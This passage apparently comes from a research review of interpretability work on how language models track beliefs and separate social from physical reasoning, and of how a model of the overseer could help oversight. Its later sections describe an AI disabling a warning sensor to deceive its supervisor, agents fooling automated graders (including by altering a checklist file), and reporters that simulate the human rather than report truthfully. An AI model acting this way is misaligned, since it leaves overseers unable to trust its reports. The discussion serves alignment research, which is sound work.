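Directions from all three tasks strongly affected answers about beliefs, and the photograph direction did slightly better than the belief direction. When the researchers shuffled the same directions among the 22 heads, the effect almost disappeared. Transfer to the other tasks was much weaker, falling to 23 per cent when the code direction was applied to photographs. Some of the shortfall may arise because the heads were chosen using the belief task, which could leave out heads that matter more for code. The shortfall could also mean that each task has its own signal alongside the shared one.

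### What the divergence signal does

In the stories, the out-of-date answer is always the location mentioned first, so a supposed divergence signal might only encode "first location". Sahin and colleagues tested this with 144 programs that varied the position of the item in question. The similarities between the divergence heads' outputs correlated strongly with whether b was a copy (0.85) and much less with position (at most 0.21).

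In a further set of programs, the question was about an item that had not changed, such as the second item of a copied list whose first item differed from the original. The heads' outputs depended on whether the list was a copy, and hardly at all on whether the item in question differed. The signal therefore seems closer to "use the separate version" than to "this answer is out of date". If it works the same way for people's beliefs, it might be active for a guard who has missed one change even when the question is about something he is right about.

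The researchers also tested whether the signal directs the later heads' attention. They measured the average difference in activations after layer 41 between false-belief and true-belief prompts, then added four times that difference to the activations for true-belief prompts. The later heads then attended more to the old location than to the current one. Subtracting the difference for false-belief prompts had the opposite effect.

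The answers changed less than the attention did. The model named the old location in 31 per cent of true-belief prompts after the addition, and the current location in only 5 per cent of false-belief prompts after the subtraction. Undoing the change in the later heads' queries removed 58 per cent of the shift in logits for the addition and 21 per cent for the subtraction, so the signal must also affect the answer in other ways.

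The addition was meant to make Alice's belief out of date, but it also affected stories without any beliefs. On questions about where something was in those stories, the average probability of the correct answer fell from 0.90 to 0.63. The model's top answer to unrelated questions almost never changed, so this wasn't general damage.

Sahin and colleagues don't rule out additional mechanisms specific to beliefs, because their method found shared heads but didn't show that there are no others. They also leave open whether the signal points to a particular stored value or just biases the model towards one of two locations. Settling this would require stories with three or more locations.

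### Where belief and reality separate

Steele and colleagues instead asked where a model keeps a belief apart from a fact. In their main example, Anna believes a red cup is blue. As the previous section described, the model uses a shared set of directions, the value slot, for both colours, and separate routers at the end of the question select which colour it reports. The slot also served questions about both belief and fact at five depths in the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, and when the stories were about materials instead of colours.

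A belief can reach this slot because the story states it or because the model infers it from what someone saw. In the second kind of story, Anna paints the cup blue, Ben paints it red, and Carol sees only one of them. Rewriting the story so that Carol saw the other painter changed the model's answer about her belief in 99 per cent of cases. When the story stated the belief outright, adding a sentence about what the person could see changed the answer in at most 5 per cent of cases. Yet a subspace found with either kind of belief also controlled the other, at 74 to 97 per cent of full strength in the models without instruction training.

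Their companion paper, *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026), suggests that the arrangement isn't special to beliefs. They tested three models with about 3 billion parameters on beliefs, paintings, dreams, films, past events and hypothetical situations. A subspace that selected the value in one kind of context also worked in the others. The average transfer was between 0.71 and 0.89, where 0 is the score of a random subspace and 1 is the score of the context's own. Beliefs were no more separate from hypothetical situations than other contexts were from each other.

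### Do the two accounts describe the same mechanism?

In both accounts, one step selects which version of the facts to use and another supplies the value. This fits the lookbacks that Prakash and colleagues traced, in which the model matches labels to fetch a word from earlier in the text. Sahin and colleagues suggest that the divergence signal selects either the stored or the current value, which a lookback then fetches. Steele and colleagues think their router may be part of the same search, but say confirming this would require experiments on the attention heads.

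But the studies vary different things. Sahin and colleagues always ask about Alice's belief and change whether she saw the truck move. Steele and colleagues keep the story the same and change whether the question is about Anna or the cup. A story in which Anna is right would help distinguish the mechanisms, because a question about her should still use the belief router even though her belief doesn't diverge from reality.

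Their methods also have different weaknesses. Sahin and colleagues patch one head at a time, which can miss effects that depend on several heads together. Steele and colleagues train a subspace to change the answer, so they may find directions that can control a model but that it doesn't normally use. They address this by removing the router from an otherwise normal run, after which the model can no longer answer that kind of question. Another check failed in the Qwen models, where inserting the belief router into a question already about a belief sometimes disrupted the answer.

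### Which edit would change only the belief?

Suppose a researcher wants the model to treat Anna as believing the cup is green, while the cup stays red. The table shows what the slot-and-router account predicts for several edits.

| Edit | Anna thinks the cup is | The cup is really |
|---|---|---|
| Intended result | green | red |
| Set the value slot to green for both questions | green | green |
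| Use the reality router for both questions | red | red |
| Use the belief router for both questions | blue | blue |
| Set the value slot to green only at the word "blue" in the sentence about Anna | green | red |

Neither overwriting the slot everywhere nor switching routers gives the intended result. Like a router, the divergence signal can switch Alice between the old location and the new one but can't send her to a third street.

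The last edit is the most promising. The two colours share directions, but they come from different words, and Steele and colleagues found that the model retrieves a value from the text when the value is needed. An edit at one word might therefore not affect the other colour. To confirm this, researchers would have to make the edit once and then ask both questions.

An inferred belief would be harder to change without also changing the facts. In a story where Carol sees Anna paint the cup blue but misses Ben painting it red, no word states what Carol believes. Changing "blue" to "green" would change her belief, but also the colour Anna painted the cup. Changing what Carol saw would avoid this, but she could then only believe the cup was one of the colours already in the story. Most of what a model represents about a real person's beliefs is probably inferred this way.

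Even a successful edit might change only the model's answers about a belief, and not its predictions of what the person will do. In one experiment in the companion paper, a rule assigned blue and green objects to Anna and red and brown ones to Ben. In Qwen2.5-3B, editing one subspace always changed the reported colour and never changed who received the object. Editing another always changed the recipient, but changed the reported colour only 32 per cent of the time. The two effects were less separate in Falcon3-3B, where the first edit also changed the recipient in 49 per cent of cases. In the guard example, a model might give the answer that the guard suspects a burglar and still predict that he will open the door.

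These results show that beliefs can be read from a model's internal representations. They also localise one step of belief tracking, since removing the belief router disrupts answers about beliefs but not about facts. They do not isolate a human component, because the model uses much of the same machinery for paintings and hypothetical situations. The experiments show how to switch between existing views, but not yet how to change one person's view without affecting anything else.

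### Would harder tasks or larger models be different?

One reply is that these tasks are too easy to require specialised machinery. The stories come from a few templates and involve only beliefs about an object's location or colour. The models are also small by current standards. Specialised machinery might appear only in larger models, or when a task requires more than retrieving an earlier value.

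In *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026) found that sensitivity to what characters implicitly know increased with model size across 41 open models. But this improvement could come from a more reliable general mechanism rather than one specific to minds. Prakash and colleagues analysed belief tracking in models with up to 405 billion parameters, and the order labels they describe also appear in tasks that only require tracking objects.

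In *On Emergent Social World Models*, Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026) provide evidence on both sides. They searched 20 models for units that responded differently to stories about mental states than to control stories, including ones about false photographs. Disabling these units reduced performance on theory-of-mind tasks more than disabling the least responsive units did, which suggests some specialisation. But in the models they checked, disabling the same units made the models worse at tracking ordinary objects by about as much. The effect on theory-of-mind tasks did not differ credibly between small, medium and large models.

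Beliefs about beliefs are a harder test. Steele and colleagues found that a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model reused the ordinary value slot when asked what Anna thinks Ben thinks, while a 14-billion-parameter model had a separate router for the nested belief. The companion paper found the same arrangement for a painting of a photograph, which suggests that it isn't specific to beliefs. Nesting also doesn't always make a question harder in the relevant way. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (2026) points out that the number of nested beliefs in a question doesn't show how many separate events a model must track to answer it.

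Other social tasks may be different. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) reports largely separate neurons for social and physical reasoning, though most of its social tasks concerned emotions, relationships and norms. Beliefs also differ from photographs because they combine with a person's goals to produce actions, which these false-belief tasks barely test. Sahin and colleagues ask where Alice would go, but she wants tacos, so the answer is simply where she thinks the truck is. A stronger test would give two people the same false belief but opposite goals, such as finding the truck and avoiding its owner. Researchers could then look for heads that affect the predictions about both people but not the answers about photographs.

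## Do language models use different neurons for people and for physics?

Predicting a person's feelings and actions requires knowing how people usually react, as well as what that person believes. For example, a guard who is praised in public will probably feel proud, and one who gets an order will probably follow it. Predicting how a latch will behave requires knowledge of metal and friction. A language model might store these two kinds of knowledge in different neurons, even if it uses the same mechanism to look up a person's outdated belief and what an old photograph shows.

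Han and colleagues looked for such a division in six open models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. Their 46 tasks cover four domains: language (8 tasks), formal reasoning such as arithmetic, logic and code (20), physical reasoning (9) and social reasoning (9). They took the domains from neuroscience, which links each to its own brain network.

### Finding the neurons behind an answer

Each layer of these models contains attention heads and a feed-forward network, which processes the activations at each word separately. Han and colleagues studied only the neurons in the feed-forward networks.

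Each task is a set of paired problems, in which a small difference reverses the answer. In one physical task, Ravi drops either a hollow rubber duck, which floats, or a heavy iron chain, which sinks. In one social task, Ali has just won or lost a competition, so he feels joyful or sad. The researchers kept only the pairs that a model got right both times, then used a method called attribution patching:

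1. They ran the model on both versions and recorded each neuron's activation just before the answer.
2. They calculated each neuron's gradient, which is how quickly the model's preference for the first answer over the second changes as that neuron's activation rises.
3. They gave each neuron a score: (activation in the first version − activation in the second) × gradient.
4. They added up each neuron's scores across the task and kept the neurons with the highest positive scores. These made up 0.1 per cent of the total, or between 1,311 and 2,523 neurons, depending on the model.

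Suppose a neuron's activation is 2 for the duck and 0.5 for the chain, and its gradient is 0.4. Its score is 1.5 × 0.4 = 0.6. A second neuron's activations differ by 3 between the two objects, but its gradient is 0.01, so its score is 0.03. The second neuron responds more strongly to the difference between the objects but has little effect on the answer.

Ordinary activation patching would need a separate run for each of more than a million neurons. Attribution patching estimates all their effects together, but it assumes that the output changes linearly with each activation, so Han and colleagues checked the results with ablations.

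### How separate are the domains?

To compare two tasks, the researchers divided the number of neurons on both lists by the number on at least one. The average overlap was 12.9 per cent for tasks in the same domain and 3.0 per cent for tasks in different domains. If each list had 2,000 neurons, two tasks in the same domain would share about 460 of them, and two in different domains about 120. The difference appeared in all six models. But the neurons for different domains were mostly mixed together in the middle and later layers, with some language neurons in the early layers too.

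In the ablations, the researchers disrupted the neurons on one task's list while the model worked on a different task. They replaced each neuron's activation with its value from the other version of the problem. For example, while the model judged an unstable object, they might give the neurons for floating and sinking their activations for a stable one. The table shows the average fall in accuracy, in percentage points.

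| Neurons from | Other tasks in the same domain | Tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 |

The social neurons had the weakest effect on their own domain. Their effect on social tasks did not differ significantly from their effect on other tasks (p = 0.074) or from the effect of other neurons on social tasks (p = 0.146).

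This kind of ablation disables the neurons but also feeds the model misleading information. In one 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, Han and colleagues set the activations to zero instead. Accuracy on other tasks in the same domain then fell by only 3.7 points for physical neurons and 1.5 for social neurons. The model kept most of its accuracy with either group zeroed, so these neurons contribute to social and physical reasoning but don't contain all of it.

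The separation also depends on how many neurons the researchers count. When they counted the top 5 per cent instead of the top 0.1 per cent, the overlap was 14.1 per cent within domains and 10.2 per cent across them. In the same Qwen model, disrupting this larger group reduced accuracy by 43.0 points within domains and 16.6 across them. Editing more than the most specialised neurons would therefore probably affect other kinds of reasoning.

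### Comparing social and physical reasoning directly

The figures for other domains are averages over three domains, so they don't show how far the social and physical neurons overlap with each other. But the averages limit the possible values. Let T be a domain's average overlap with the other domains, multiplied by the number of task pairs in that average. T is 1,612 for formal reasoning, 304 for language, 1,565 for physical reasoning and 999 for social reasoning. The total for the social–physical pairs is then

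½ × (T_physical + T_social − T_formal − T_language) + X

where X is the total for the language–formal pairs, which must be between 0 and 304. Dividing by the 81 social–physical pairs gives an average overlap of about 4 to 8 per cent. For comparison, the average is 12.7 per cent between two physical tasks and 8.6 per cent between two social tasks.

The same calculation for the ablations gives an average fall in accuracy of about 6 to 7 points when researchers disrupt physical neurons during social tasks or social neurons during physical tasks. Disrupting social neurons during other social tasks lowers accuracy by 7.9 points. Both ranges are inferred from rounded averages, and the ablation range also assumes that disrupting one domain's neurons doesn't improve accuracy in another on average. But weighting the published figures in the same way reproduces the overall averages Han and colleagues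 report.

The separation between people and physics therefore seems much weaker than the overall averages suggest. Some of the overlap may come from the question format. Seven of the physical tasks and three of the social ones begin with two solved examples, so a model might use some of the same neurons to follow that pattern.

### What counts as social reasoning?

| Social task | Difference between the two versions | Answers |
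|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Ali sees a candle inside or outside the bakery | believes or doubts that it is in the bakery |
| Desires | Ali goes to the gym or the library every day | wants to exercise or study |
| Basic emotions | Ali wins or loses a competition | joyful or sad |
| Social emotions | Ali praises or shames Wei in front of the class | Wei is proud or ashamed |
| Emotions, after two solved examples | Mei sees the northern lights, or nobody comes to her party | joy or sadness |
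| Interactions | Ali makes Wei feel better or worse | helping or coercing |
| Relationships | Ali gives Wei orders or gets orders from Wei | boss or subordinate |
| Social norms | Luca gives a friend some space, or opens a sibling's package | appropriate or inappropriate |
| Morality | Ali refuses to lie for a friend, or lets a colleague take the blame for a shared mistake | moral or immoral |

Only the first task is about what someone believes, and the right answer always matches what Ali has just seen. None of the tasks tests false beliefs, and none requires predicting what a person will do given both a belief and a goal, as the human component in the guard's formula must. The social neurons may therefore contain general knowledge about feelings and relationships instead of a model of any particular person's mind.

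### Could the neurons just reflect the topic?

Social questions mention people and feelings, while physical questions mention objects and materials. A model might therefore use different neurons for the two because the wording differs, not because the reasoning does. Han and colleagues tested this possibility in two ways.

They first applied the same method to GPT-2, an old model with 124 million parameters. GPT-2 got both versions right for 77 per cent of the language problems but for only 3 to 9 per cent in the other three domains, since it usually preferred the same answer to both. The overlap within domains was 2.67 times the overlap across them. This ratio fell to 1.57 without the language tasks. In the large models, it averaged 4.4 with all the tasks included. So the questions alone don't produce the full pattern. But GPT-2 rarely detected the differences between the paired problems,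 which left the method with little to measure. A more capable model could still have neurons that respond to topics.

The second check addresses that possibility more directly. The researchers used four measures of how similar the tasks' questions were, from counting shared words to comparing the meanings of whole questions. They grouped the tasks by each measure and scored how well the groups matched the four domains, with 1 being a perfect match and 0 being chance. Grouping by shared neurons scored 0.78, while the best of the four measures scored 0.39. Tasks in the same domain also shared more neurons than the similarity of their questions would predict.

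These measures compared the questions but not the answers. Since the neurons were active just before the answer, some might help choose between words for feelings or between words for what objects do. Asking the model to answer every question with "A" or "B" would help test this.

### Looking for units that respond to minds

In functional localisation, neuroscientists find a brain region by comparing its responses to two kinds of material, as Saxe and Kanwisher did with beliefs and photographs. In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) applied this method to language models. They recorded the activations at the output of each layer and used a statistical test to select the units that responded most strongly to one kind of material.

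To find the units used for language, they compared the models' responses to 240 sentences and 240 strings of made-up words. After they disabled the top 1 per cent of the selected units, several models could no longer complete "The quick brown fox" sensibly. When they disabled the same number of random units instead, the models usually still gave the familiar ending. Only four of the ten models had units with a specialised effect on social reasoning, and only three had such units for formal reasoning.

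One possible explanation is that the social comparison used only ten pairs of stories. A more basic problem is that the method may not find the units that matter for a task. *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (Jamaa, AlKhamissi et al., 2025) raises this doubt, based on tests of 11 language models and five models that also process images. Disabling the units that responded least sometimes did more damage than disabling those that responded most, and units selected with mathematical problems often affected theory of mind more than units selected with theory-of-mind stories did. Attribution patching reduces the risk of selecting the wrong units by also using the gradient.

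Tsvilodub and colleagues used much more material, with 100 new stories for each condition. Besides false beliefs, the stories covered what speakers mean, decisions in economic games and moral responsibility. They asked whether theory of mind shares mechanisms with pragmatic reasoning, the ability to work out what someone means beyond the literal words, as with irony. Across 48 models, accuracy on the two kinds of task correlated at 0.68. A model's theory-of-mind score also predicted its pragmatic score better than its general language score did.

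Tsvilodub and colleagues take this correlation, together with their ablation results, as suggestive evidence that the two abilities share mechanisms. That would fit a human component that a model reuses for different social tasks. But the abilities could also be correlated because both depend on another skill, possibly object tracking, which got worse when the researchers disabled the theory-of-mind units.

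PsyPost's *Social reasoning in AI traced to an extremely small set of parameters* reports on research that found a similar overlap. Changing as little as 0.001 per cent of a model's parameters greatly reduced its theory-of-mind accuracy, while changing the same number of randomly chosen parameters had almost no effect. But the targeted change also made the models worse at locating information in a text. *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities* describes a less localised arrangement, in which models form distinct clusters of modules but lack the sharp specialisation of some biological systems.

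### Do the neuron and attention-head results conflict?

Han and colleagues found partly separate neurons for social reasoning, while Sahin and colleagues found attention heads shared across tasks about beliefs, photographs and Python lists. The two studies examined different parts of the models and used different tasks, so their results may not conflict.

| Research | What the researchers examined | Tasks | What they varied |
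|---|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues | feed-forward neurons | 46 tasks, none with false beliefs | a detail of the problem, along with the answer |
| Sahin and colleagues | attention heads | beliefs, photographs and code | whether something was out of date, the answer, or both |
| Steele and colleagues | directions in the activations | beliefs and facts about objects | the value in the answer, or whether the question was about a belief or a fact |
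| Tsvilodub and colleagues | units at the output of each layer | theory of mind and pragmatics | stories about mental states or control stories |

The results would be consistent with each other if attention heads retrieve information in much the same way for all kinds of questions, while some feed-forward neurons supply knowledge specific to people or objects. For example, attention might retrieve the fact that Ali shamed Wei, and the social neurons might then make "ashamed" a more likely answer. This is an inference that none of these experiments tested. A simple false-belief question might hardly use the social neurons, because it needs little social knowledge once the model has found the right location.

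To test this explanation, researchers could run attribution patching on the heads and neurons of one model, using tasks about false beliefs, outdated photographs and emotions. If the explanation is right, the belief and photograph tasks should share many heads. The model should also use more of its neurons for other social tasks when the people in the belief questions have opposite goals, as suggested in the previous section. If the belief and photograph tasks still shared just as many neurons after that change, the social neurons would have little to do with predicting what a person will do from their beliefs and goals.

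### Do a model's experts specialise on their own?

Many large models are mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. If some experts handled people and others handled physics, a researcher could disable or replace one group. But the router may often send tokens about a topic to an expert that matters little for that topic.

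Salomone, Gandhi and Asaria (2026), in *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?*, tested specialisation in Command A+, a model with 218 billion parameters. Each layer has 128 experts, of which the router chooses eight for each token, plus one that is always active. The researchers recorded which experts the router favoured for mathematics, code, general reasoning, Arabic, Chinese and Spanish. They assigned 16 experts to each category and registered their predictions before disabling any experts.

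A group counted as a module if it met two conditions. Disabling it had to harm the model's text prediction in the group's own category more than disabling 16 random experts did. It also had to harm prediction in each related category at most a third as much as in its own.

Only the Arabic group clearly met both conditions. Disabling it raised the model's perplexity on Arabic text from 8.2 to 49, which is roughly like choosing among 49 equally likely next tokens instead of eight. The Spanish and mathematics groups also passed on the measured averages, though Spanish did so by only 0.002. Neither passed once Salomone and colleagues allowed for uncertainty in those averages.

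The results for the other groups also depended on the test. Disabling the mathematics experts seemed to affect mainly mathematics when the researchers measured how well the model predicted correct solutions. When the model had to solve problems itself, accuracy fell by 16 points in mathematics and 11 in general reasoning, although these tests had only 25 and 80 questions, respectively. Disabling the code experts didn't change how many programming problems the model solved, but it made the model much worse at predicting the text of those problems.

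The experiment didn't include groups for social or physical reasoning, and it covers only one model, apart from a check of the method on another. It doesn't contradict Han and colleagues' results. Sixteen experts in every layer are an eighth of the total, a far larger share than 0.1 per cent of the neurons, and Han and colleagues' domains also became less separate as they included more neurons.

The one-third rule is still a useful standard for people and physics. Han and colleagues' two groups of neurons would both pass only if disrupting the social neurons reduced physical accuracy by at most 2.6 points and disrupting the physical neurons reduced social accuracy by at most 5.3. Those limits average 4.0 points, but the calculation above puts the average reduction at 5.8 points or more. If the calculation's assumptions are right, at least one group would fail.

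### Training separate experts

Engineers can also assign roles to the experts during training. AlKhamissi, De Sabbata and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners*, did this with five models of up to 3 billion parameters. They made four copies of each layer, to serve as experts for language, logic, social reasoning and knowledge of the world. A router sends each token to one of the four at every layer. The training had three stages:

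1. The researchers trained the experts on 3,055 examples with worked answers. GPT-4o labelled each sentence with the most suitable expert, and only that expert processed it.
2. They froze the experts and trained the routers on the same examples, so that the model could choose for itself.
3. They trained the whole model on 939,000 ordinary examples without any labels.

The experts stayed largely specialised through the third stage, even though nothing in it required them to. The router also tended to send the social expert sentences that people had independently rated as being about mental states, with a correlation of 0.7.

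Removing the logic expert greatly reduced accuracy on mathematics problems, while removing the social expert slightly improved it. Removing the language expert harmed most tasks. On MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, the effect of removing each expert varied by subject. Some tasks in a harder reasoning test relied on several experts. In the researchers' examples of open-ended answers, removing the social expert made the model more analytical and less empathetic.

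The experiments show that the models can do mathematics without the social expert, but not that predicting people depends on it, because these benchmarks don't include a dedicated theory-of-mind test. The stories used to locate theory-of-mind units also didn't reliably identify the social expert, though they worked better in the larger model.

The four experts also don't correspond to people and physics. In the training data, physics problems were assigned to the logic expert, and everyday physical knowledge, biology and chemistry to the world expert. AlKhamissi and colleagues suggest that adding a separate expert for intuitive physics could be useful.

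Assigning each sentence to an expert also divides text by topic rather than by cause. A sentence about whether a guard will open a door could go to the social expert, which might then learn both the guard's habits and how the latch works. To separate the two, the social expert would have to predict only what the guard does, and another expert would have to predict what happens to the door.

An alternative design gave the experts separate feed-forward networks but shared attention. The experts specialised as intended in a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, but not in a 3-billion-parameter one. Separating only the feed-forward neurons may therefore not be enough to make experts specialise, although the result could also depend on this training method. The 3-billion-parameter version of the main design scored slightly lower on MMLU than an ordinary model trained on similar data (45.4 per cent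 compared with 48.6 per cent).

### Controlling where a model learns

The researchers divided all of these models after they had been trained on large amounts of text. *Emergent Modularity in Pre-trained Transformers* (2023) found that a model's modular structure stabilizes early in training, before its individual neurons do. It might therefore be easier to divide a model from the start of training.

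Gradient routing, which Alex Cloud and colleagues introduced in 2024, can do this by controlling which parameters learn from which examples. In ordinary training, each example adjusts all the parameters that affected the prediction. In its simplest form, gradient routing multiplies each adjustment by a mask:

change in parameter = −step size × mask × gradient

If the mask is 0 for a particular example and parameter, that example does not contribute to the parameter's update, but the network can still use the parameter to make its prediction.

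Cloud and colleagues used this to train a network that compressed images of handwritten digits. One half of its internal code learned to represent the digits 0 to 4, and the other half the digits 5 to 9. They also trained language models to keep unwanted knowledge in one set of parameters, which they could then delete. They didn't have to label every example of that knowledge, because those parameters tended to absorb related knowledge from unlabelled examples.

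In 2025, Igor Shilov and colleagues used a related method in *Beyond Data Filtering* to confine knowledge of biology to one part of a small model trained on Wikipedia. After they deleted that part, restoring the knowledge took about seven times as much training as it did after a standard method for making models forget.

Researchers could use examples about human choices to update one block of parameters, and examples about physical outcomes to update the rest. They would also need to keep the rest of the network from relying on the first block for physical predictions, because otherwise replacing that block could disrupt those predictions too.

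Assigning examples to blocks would be harder than separating digits or biology articles. "The guard stayed in his chair" describes the guard's choice, and "the latch jammed" describes a physical outcome, but "the door stayed shut" could result from either. If the researchers labelled every such sentence as about people, the human block would learn to attribute latch failures to the guard's habits and would wrongly predict that replacing the guard could fix them.

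## What would a separate model of the overseer allow?

Suppose an AI system maintains the lifts in an office building, and a supervisor approves or rejects its work. One lift develops a brake fault. The AI can repair it, which takes the lift out of service for a morning, or disable the warning sensor, which keeps the supervisor's dashboard green while the lift runs with a bad brake. An AI trained on her approval has reason to predict both what will happen to the brake and what she will believe about it. If its world model kept these predictions separate, researchers could use the part that represents her in at least four ways.

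| Use | What researchers would do | Grade of separation needed |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | compare what the AI predicts about the brake with what it predicts the supervisor will believe | readable |
| Substituting | score each plan by the predicted approval of a supervisor who knows all the facts | separately editable, or replaceable to bring in a different overseer |
| Cutting | score each plan as if it could not work by misleading her | separately editable |
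| Removing | build the AI without a model of her | localised, if they remove the model after training |

The overseer might also be a grader. Its "belief" is whatever information its score depends on, and that can be wrong too. Lang and Forré cite an experiment in which an automated overseer couldn't tell whether an agent had reached a diamond, which was good, or a ghost, which was bad. The agent learned to approach the ghost. In another experiment, a language model altered a file so that a checklist seemed complete, and the automated evaluator didn't detect the change. Institutions such as regulators are harder to model because their members see different documents and may disagree about what the documents show.

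### Reading: does the AI expect the overseer to be wrong?

One probe could read whether the AI predicts a faulty brake, and another whether it predicts that the supervisor will think the brake is sound. If it predicts both, that would be a warning. Most differences between what the AI predicts and what it expects her to believe would involve harmless details, such as the colour of the wiring, so researchers would look for differences that would change whether she approves if she knew about them.

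The first probe is the harder one to build. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) explain why in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report for the Alignment Research Center, using the example of a building that protects a diamond. A network predicts what a camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, and the system carries out the sequence whose predicted video people like best. Swapping the diamond for a fake could produce a video that people like very much. To predict that video accurately, the network probably has to represent the swap. They therefore give the network a second output, called a reporter, and train it to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?"

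People can supply reliable answers only when they know what happened. At least two reporters would fit those answers:

- The **direct translator** takes the network's own representation of the situation and expresses it in human terms.
- The **human simulator** predicts what a person would conclude from the video and the actions.

A model that answers honestly and one that simulates the human give the same answers whenever the person is right. If some of the training answers are mistaken, the human simulator fits the training data better because it reproduces the mistakes. The two also give different answers when tampering is too sophisticated for people to notice, which is when an honest answer matters most.

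The probe for the brake has the same weakness. If researchers train it only on faults that the supervisor diagnosed correctly, it may learn to detect whether she will think the brake is faulty. Both probes would then indicate a sound brake after the AI disabled the sensor, giving no warning.

Christiano and colleagues consider several ways to make training favour the direct translator, and find a possible failure for each. One is to penalise complexity, since a human simulator has to contain a whole model of a person. But if the network represents the world as atoms, translating "there are two people in the room" into its terms might be even more complicated. Another is to penalise reporters that rely on the last things the network computes, because the human simulator needs the finished video. But a robber might first make the camera show a safe diamond whatever happens, and then steal the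 diamond only if nobody can detect it. The network can then compute what people will believe before it computes whether the theft takes place.

With a separate model of the overseer, we could also reject any reporter that resembles it too closely. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, which reviews 197 proposals from a contest, discusses ideas of this kind. The objection is that a human simulator could scramble its calculations so that no comparison would detect the resemblance. If direct translation is complicated enough, even the scrambled simulator would be simpler, and training might produce it instead.

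These counterexamples show what could happen in the worst case, not what ordinary training is likely to produce. The comparison may still catch human simulators that were under no pressure to avoid detection. Researchers could also test the brake probe on old cases where engineers later found a fault the supervisor had missed. Passing would rule out that the probe simulates that supervisor, but it could still simulate a more careful person who misses some kinds of tampering.

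### Crediting feedback to what the evaluator believed

Reading the overseer's beliefs could also help an AI learn from mistaken feedback. In a simulation from 2017, evaluators watching a video sometimes thought a robot hand was holding a ball when it was only in front of it, and they rewarded the wrong behaviour. Lang and Forré propose crediting the reward to what the evaluators thought they saw, which was grasping the ball. They describe each event by its features:

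- True value = Σ (strength of each feature) × (value of that feature)
- Feedback = Σ (strength the evaluator believes it has) × (value of that feature)

Suppose the two features are a sound brake and a green dashboard. On Monday the supervisor sees a green dashboard, believes the brake is sound, and gives a score of 10. On Tuesday she sees a green dashboard just after watching the brake fail a manual test, and gives a score of 1. So she values a green dashboard at 1 and a sound brake at 9. If it turns out that the AI had disabled the sensor on Monday, its work that day was worth 1, not 10.

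Monday's score alone would not be enough, because any two values that add up to 10 would fit it. Lang and Forré prove that this ambiguity disappears if adding and scaling the evaluator's beliefs can produce every combination of features that can really occur. In this example, Monday's belief minus Tuesday's gives a sound brake without a green dashboard.

The method needs an accurate account of what the supervisor believed. If the AI assumed that she knew about the bad brake on Monday, it would conclude that she had given 10 points for hiding it. Lang and Forré show that an approximate belief model can be enough if a linear map can convert its features into the person's own in a way that is consistent with the person's beliefs. They suggest building one from a large pretrained model, but their work is theoretical and includes no experiments.

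### Substituting: the approval of an informed overseer

Researchers could score each plan by what the supervisor would say if she knew everything relevant, instead of waiting for her verdict. The AI would predict the plan's physical results, add them to the modelled supervisor's beliefs without changing her goals, and predict her approval. With invented numbers, the two plans might score as follows.

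| Plan | Real supervisor | Informed supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| Repair the brake | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Disable the sensor | 0.9 | 0.2 |

An AI that maximises the real supervisor's approval disables the sensor, while one that maximises the informed supervisor's approval repairs the brake. Surprise inspections could have a similar effect. If the supervisor has a probability p of finding out before she gives her verdict, disabling the sensor gets an average approval of 0.9 − 0.7p, which is less than the 0.8 for repairing the brake once p exceeds 1/7. Substituting the informed supervisor has the same effect as setting p to 1, without anyone having to inspect the lift. But an inspector looks at the real brake, whereas the informed supervisor knows only what the AI's world model contains, so she misses any fault the AI hasn't noticed.

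The modelled goals also have to be right. Suppose one model represents the supervisor as wanting safe lifts and another as wanting a green dashboard. Both can predict approval of 0.8 for the repair and 0.9 for disabling the sensor, because she normally takes a green dashboard as a sign of safety. If she knows the facts, the first model predicts 0.2 for disabling the sensor, while the second still predicts 0.9. An AI that used the second model would therefore disable the sensor and hide the fault, even if it aimed for her informed approval. Her reactions to faults that came to light later could reveal the error in the model. Her everyday approval can't, for the same reason that behaviour alone doesn't identify a person's goals.

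Giving an overseer the facts is also harder than it sounds. Arbital's *Informed oversight* points out that overseeing an agent through rewards can be difficult even for an overseer smarter than the agent. A fuller version, *informed oversight*, considers showing the overseer the agent's thought processes too, but the overseer would then have to understand how the agent's mind is organised. In the lift example, the AI would have to translate its representation of the brake into terms the supervisor understands. This is what the direct translator does, so substitution doesn't avoid the problem of eliciting latent knowledge.

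A related idea is to train a model on the judgements of increasingly well-informed evaluators, and then extrapolate to one who knows everything. The Alignment Research Center objects that the model might instead learn to imitate an evaluator who is only somewhat better than the best in its training data. Some tampering would still fool that evaluator, and an AI that searches through thousands of plans is likely to find such tampering.

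Substitution needs a human component that researchers can edit separately to put a particular belief in place. Experiments on beliefs about characters in stories haven't yet demonstrated such an edit, though researchers have begun to change models' beliefs about their graders, as the next section describes.

### Finding the overseer's goals in the world model

Some proposals would look for the overseer's goals inside the world model and have the AI pursue them directly. *Finding Goals in the World Model* (2022) would first find the AI's operator there and read off the operator's policy. It would then weight each possible goal by how simple it is and how well the policy serves it:

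weight = 2^(−length of the goal's description in bits) ÷ (share of random policies that do at least as well)

For example, suppose "wants safe lifts" takes five more bits to describe than "wants a green dashboard", which divides the relative weight of the safety goal by 32. Suppose also that only one random policy in 1,000 does as well as the supervisor at keeping lifts safe, while one in 10 does as well at keeping the dashboard green. That multiplies the relative weight of the safety goal by 100, so it ends up with about three times the weight of the dashboard goal.

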